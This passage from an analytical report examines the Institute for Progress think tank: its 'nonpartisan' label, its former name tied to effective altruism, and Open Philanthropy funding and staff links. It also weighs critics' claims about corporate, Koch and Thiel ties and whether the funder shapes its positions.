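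The reply is that claiming to be nonpartisan does not mean claiming to be neutral on policy. Treasury regulations support this, since they allow "nonpartisan analysis" to argue for a viewpoint as long as it gives readers enough facts to reach their own conclusions. Ordinary usage in Washington is just as permissive. Das Progressive Zentrum's *Center for American Progress Action* describes the Center for American Progress Action Fund, the sister organization of a think tank founded to promote a liberal agenda, as both "nonpartisan" and devoted to "bold, progressive ideas."

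IFP uses the word "nonpartisan" correctly. But if the Center for American Progress Action Fund can also be nonpartisan, readers can learn very little from the label about what an organization wants. IFP's papers are better read as arguments for its program. They may be well researched and still leave out the best case for the other side. A Republican who wants less immigration and a Democrat who wants stricter environmental review both have reason to see IFP as an opponent, even if it has many allies in their parties.

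## How IFP's ties to effective altruism and the progress movement have been described

Writers have placed IFP in the effective altruism, progress and newer abundance movements, and critics have linked it to Charles Koch and Peter Thiel. IFP has also changed how it describes itself.

### The earlier name

IFP filed its first tax return under the name "Institute for Progress and Altruism". The return, which Siviq reproduces, covers the last four months of 2021, and Stapp signed it in February 2023. By then the founders had been using the shorter name in public for more than a year. In the return, IFP said its job was to bring Washington policymakers the best thinking from progress studies and effective altruism.

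IFP used almost the same sentence in its 2022 return but dropped it from its 2023 return, which the IRS received in November 2024, according to Cause IQ. The wording therefore changed between November 2023 and November 2024. The new text mentions neither movement and says that IFP works across the political spectrum "to make it easier to build the future". IFP's Charity Navigator profile uses similar wording.

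The date of the legal name change is less certain. Give Freely's *Institute For Progress And Altruism*, a directory entry from July 2024, still used the old name, but its figures came from the 2022 return. A charity normally has to amend its governing documents to change its legal name, and IFP reported no significant amendments in 2022 or 2024. This suggests that the legal name changed in 2023, unless it changed after 2024 or has not changed at all.

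The dates only partly support reading the change as a retreat from effective altruism after FTX collapsed in November 2022. The founders left "Altruism" out of the public name ten months before the collapse, and IFP filed two returns after it that still credited the movement, though possibly only because nobody had revised the text. When IFP did revise it, it removed progress studies too, which suggests that it wanted to appeal to people outside both movements.

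IFP publicly stressed progress from the beginning. In its launch essay, it placed itself beside center-left writers such as Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who were calling for an "abundance agenda", and beside center-right researchers. Its first joint project also had a progress label. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Progress Studies Policy Accelerator* (2022), 18 contributors spent seven weeks drafting policy memos on topics such as research funding and American competitiveness.

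### What IFP shares with effective altruism

The clearest thing IFP took from effective altruism is its test for choosing subjects. In the formal version, effective altruists multiply the three factors:

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort that one extra dollar buys, which is greater when few people already work on the problem.

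IFP used a looser version of the formula. McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on progress in science funding, immigration, and biosecurity* explains, in introducing an interview with Stapp, that the founders took "neglected" to mean neglected by other researchers and "tractable" to mean politically tractable. The formula doesn't specify whose welfare counts or what counts as good, so a group can adopt it without adopting effective altruism's goals.

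IFP's goals overlap with those of effective altruism. Biosecurity, one of IFP's first topics, is a standard effective altruist cause, and IFP's promise to safeguard "humanity's future" resembles effective altruists' concern with catastrophic risks. But effective altruists usually compare causes worldwide, while IFP works on American policy.

The two movements also differ in what drives them and how they reason. In Asterisk's *The EA-Progress Studies War Is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, one participant said some people come to progress studies to defend Enlightenment values such as reason, industry and liberty, or because technological progress seems to have slowed over the past 50 years. The participant also thought effective altruists were generally more willing to trust conclusions drawn from models.

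Effective altruists disagree about whether work like IFP's belongs to their movement. When Open Philanthropy announced its Abundance and Growth Fund on the EA Forum in 2025, one commenter thought it resembled ordinary center-left technology philanthropy. Another thought the people behind progress studies were mostly libertarian and right of center. Several commenters asked how spending in the United States could compete with helping the world's poorest people.

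Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered with its cost-effectiveness estimates. Open Philanthropy measures grants against the good done by giving cash to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which it calls 1x. It valued average spending on scientific research at 70x, while its bar for new grants was about 2,100x. A grant to improve science policy therefore had to do about 30 times as much good per dollar as paying for research directly. IFP's second round of support, $9.3 million, would have to do as much good as about $280 million of research spending.

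That is possible if a small think tank can change how a federal agency spends billions. Berger said the grantmaker's innovation policy work had cleared the bar so far, but agreed it was reasonable to doubt whether such grants could do so. He gave no calculation for IFP itself. So the funder's case for its innovation policy grants, including those to IFP, uses effective altruist methods but depends on a political judgment that outsiders can't easily check.

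### Staff who moved to the funder

The 70x figure comes from research by the economist Matt Clancy. He was IFP's senior innovation economist before joining the grantmaker in November 2022, and he remained a senior fellow at IFP, according to Open Philanthropy's *Matt Clancy*. He was the first lead of the grantmaker's Innovation Policy program, according to Coefficient Giving's *Matt Clancy*.

Good Ventures made its $7.8 million grant to IFP four months after Clancy joined Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress General Support 2023* lists the round that included this grant under innovation policy, the area Clancy had been hired to lead. IFP's largest known grant therefore came from a program led by a former IFP employee who was still an IFP fellow. Whether Clancy recommended the grant or stepped aside is not public. Open Philanthropy had backed IFP before hiring him,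 so his arrival can't explain why the relationship began.

Clancy took over the Abundance and Growth Fund on an interim basis in March 2025. Coefficient Giving later gave him the job permanently after a competitive search and mentioned his IFP fellowship in the announcement. The Institute for Progress's *Matt Clancy* lists him as both a non-resident senior fellow at IFP and a program director at Coefficient Giving. Both organizations have disclosed the fellowship, but disclosure doesn't settle who makes decisions where the two roles conflict.

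Watney's move in July 2026 added a second link. As managing director of public policy, Watney now oversees the fund that Clancy runs. Coefficient Giving's announcement quoted Watney as excited to "reunite" with a former IFP colleague.

Coefficient Giving has not said publicly who would decide on a grant to IFP. If only Watney recused himself, the decision would go to Clancy, who has his own tie to IFP and works under Watney. A more convincing rule would have the decision made by someone senior to both, or by a reviewer outside their part of the organization.

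AI grants could also come through Luke Muehlhauser, who previously ran the US AI policy portfolio and still leads a separate team that may make some grants in the area. Coefficient Giving hopes, however, that Watney will eventually take over all of that work.

IFP reviews its conflict-of-interest policy every year with managers and directors, according to its 2024 return. The policy would apply to Watney's seat on IFP's board, but it can't govern how Coefficient Giving chooses its grantees.

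### Criticism from the left

The most detailed published criticism of IFP's ties came from the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group. In November 2024, The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, published *The Abundance Agenda* by the group's Dylan Gyauch-Lewis. Gyauch-Lewis calls abundance a new label for the free-market policies that many Democrats had abandoned, and says the movement gave "shelter to effective altruists" who wanted a name that FTX had not tainted.

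Gyauch-Lewis writes that IFP "has a bevy of corporate ties". The table compares the article's main claims with other evidence.

| Claim about IFP | What other evidence shows | Type of link |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation for American Innovation gave it $110,000 in 2022 | Not on the partial public lists of IFP's donors, though Zachary Graves of the foundation is on IFP's board | Direct gift from a nonprofit |
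| Open Philanthropy, Patrick Collison and Sam Bankman-Fried funded it | Confirmed | Direct gifts |
| Emergent Ventures funded it | Confirmed, amount unknown | Direct gift |
| Schmidt Futures funded it | Unconfirmed | Direct gift, if correct |
| Thiel's money launched Emergent Ventures | Concerns Emergent Ventures, not IFP | One step removed |
| Koch backs the Mercatus Center, which runs Emergent Ventures | Concerns Mercatus, not IFP | Two steps removed |
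| Both founders worked at Mercatus | True of Watney, unconfirmed for Stapp | Past employment |
| A director works at Mercatus | IFP's outside directors had other employers in 2024 | Probably out of date |
| IFP is "extremely pro-crypto" | Cryptocurrency is not one of its five policy areas | Founders' personal remarks |

The $110,000 gift is the most important of the unconfirmed claims. It would equal about 11% of the contributions in IFP's main accounts for 2022, and it would mean an outside director's employer was also a donor. The gift should be easy to check, because US charities itemize their larger grants in their tax returns. The foundation was called Lincoln Network until 2023, so the payment may appear under that name.

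The same gift links IFP to Koch more directly than the connection through Mercatus does, because the article says Koch provided seed money for the foundation. IFP also co-hosted the Abundance 2024 conference, which Koch's organization Stand Together sponsored. This shows that IFP was willing to work with Koch's network, but not that it received Koch money or changed a position to please him.

Thiel's connection is weaker still. He helped start Emergent Ventures in 2018, more than three years before IFP's launch, and other people chose its grantees. By the same reasoning, nearly every recipient of an Emergent Ventures grant has a tie to Thiel. Such a tie is some evidence of the circles IFP's founders moved in but very little evidence of who controls IFP.

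The claim about cryptocurrency has the least support. It relies on one founder's suggestion that governments pay unemployment benefits through crypto wallets, and the other's promotion of Bitcoin for people in developing countries without banking services. IFP did accept money that Bankman-Fried had made in crypto, which is better evidence of a tie to the industry than either remark.

None of the payments the article attributes to IFP's donors came from a company, so its claims are compatible with IFP's ban on corporate gifts. But the ban doesn't cover personal gifts, and some of IFP's donors are close to large companies. John Arnold, whose foundation also funds IFP, sits on Meta's board. It is fair to call those connections "corporate ties" in the sense of personal ties to companies, but the phrase is misleading if readers take it to mean corporate funding.

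The article also notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The marriage links Anthropic to IFP's funder, not to IFP itself, but it is more relevant to IFP's AI work than anything the article says about Koch or Thiel, because Open Philanthropy supplied most of IFP's money.

In August 2025, the Revolving Door Project (2025) widened its criticism, releasing a report with the Open Markets Institute on the abundance movement's policies. One of its authors called abundance "a corporate-backed effort" to repackage old ideas. A report on the movement's funders followed in September. The Revolving Door Project's announcement of that report, *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), argued that many supporters were comfortable sharing a stage with groups funded by oil money and Trump's backers.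 Neither announcement names IFP.

Gyauch-Lewis wrote about the subject again in June 2026, citing leaked fundraising documents from the Abundance Network, a political organizing group. One described $260 million a year in commitments from three billionaires, including $120 million from Arnold and $40 million from Moskovitz. Zack Rosen, the group's founder, told The American Prospect that the total was an estimate, that the figure for Arnold was wrong, and that actual grants were probably closer to $40 million.

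The article doesn't mention IFP, but its figure of $40 million a year may include money that IFP could receive, because it matches the Abundance and Growth Fund's planned annual spending. If Rosen counted that fund as Moskovitz's contribution, the document mixed grants for policy research with money for political organizing and credited Moskovitz with twice what Good Ventures had promised, since other donors supply half of the fund. Arnold and Moskovitz support both IFP and the wider movement, but that doesn't make IFP part of the Abundance Network's campaigns.

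### Criticism of an effective altruist network

Another criticism is that Open Philanthropy's money has created a network of groups that steers American AI policy. Opponents of AI regulation and of chip export controls could make the same criticism of IFP, but the best-known versions are aimed at other organizations.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) blames the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, another Open Philanthropy grantee, for the chip controls of October 2022. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) draws on a Politico investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in government. The passage it quotes lists the Georgetown center, RAND and the Center for a New American Security as recipients of Open Philanthropy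 money. The right-leaning Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* also focuses on Horizon.

Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported in 2023 that some new groups wanted tighter limits on chip exports or on advanced AI models. It traced the funding of one, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, to Open Philanthropy.

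A critic could easily extend the argument to IFP, which has the same main funder and wants the United States to increase its AI lead over China. The Examiner also reported that Horizon received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which probably passed on most of IFP's 2023 grant too. But a common funder does not show that the groups coordinate or agree. IFP wants to speed up many technologies that some effective altruists would rather slow down, so a critic would need to identify particular positions that IFP took from the network.

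### Selection and influence

IFP's defenders can explain its agreement with its main funder more simply by saying that the funder picked people who already agreed with it. Coefficient Giving says it has long admired Watney's policy knowledge and eye for talent, and credits IFP with an "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", meaning changes that would not have happened without IFP. Open Philanthropy's example of a major policy win was IFP's partnership with the National Science Foundation to test new ways of funding risky, ambitious research. A funder has reason to praise organizations it backed early, but the partnership is a specific result that others can examine.

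The order of events gives selection some support. Watney was already working on skilled immigration, science funding and AI at the Progressive Policy Institute before IFP existed, according to a Federation of American Scientists biography. IFP also published its mission ten months before Open Philanthropy launched its Innovation Policy program. Open Philanthropy said the program sought growth "without unduly increasing risks from emerging technologies", which is close to IFP's mission. Clancy came from IFP to lead the program, so some of the similarity may have come from IFP.

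But the order of events doesn't rule out influence. Open Philanthropy recommended its first grant to IFP in October 2021, so the founders knew who their main funder would be when they wrote their launch essay. Biosecurity was the early topic least connected to Watney's previous work, and it was already one of Open Philanthropy's priorities. The COVID-19 pandemic explains the choice equally well, since almost any new science policy group in 2021 had reason to work on preventing the next pandemic.

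Cases where IFP's and Coefficient Giving's interests diverged would be more useful evidence. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in a subject and IFP kept working on it with other money, that would suggest IFP had chosen the subject for its own reasons. If IFP changed its position soon after receiving a grant, and similar think tanks with other donors did not, that would suggest the funder had influenced it. IFP has disagreed with both Biden and Trump, which shows distance from the parties but not from Coefficient Giving.

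Unrestricted grants make direct control less likely, but they do less to prevent self-censorship. Self-censorship is also harder to detect, because tax returns don't show projects that nobody proposed.

By choosing whom to fund, Open Philanthropy also influences which ideas policymakers hear, even if every IFP paper is sincere and the funder has no effect on IFP's views. IFP reported three employees in 2021 and 16 in 2024, and Open Philanthropy's money largely made that growth possible. People with different views on immigration or AI may have equally good arguments but no full-time staff to bring them to Congress.

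The staff moves will make the two explanations harder to tell apart. Watney and Clancy brought ideas from IFP to Coefficient Giving, and they may fund other groups that share those ideas. If IFP and its funder continue to agree, their published work won't show which persuaded the other. Grant applications, drafts and records of rejected projects might, but think tanks and foundations rarely publish those.
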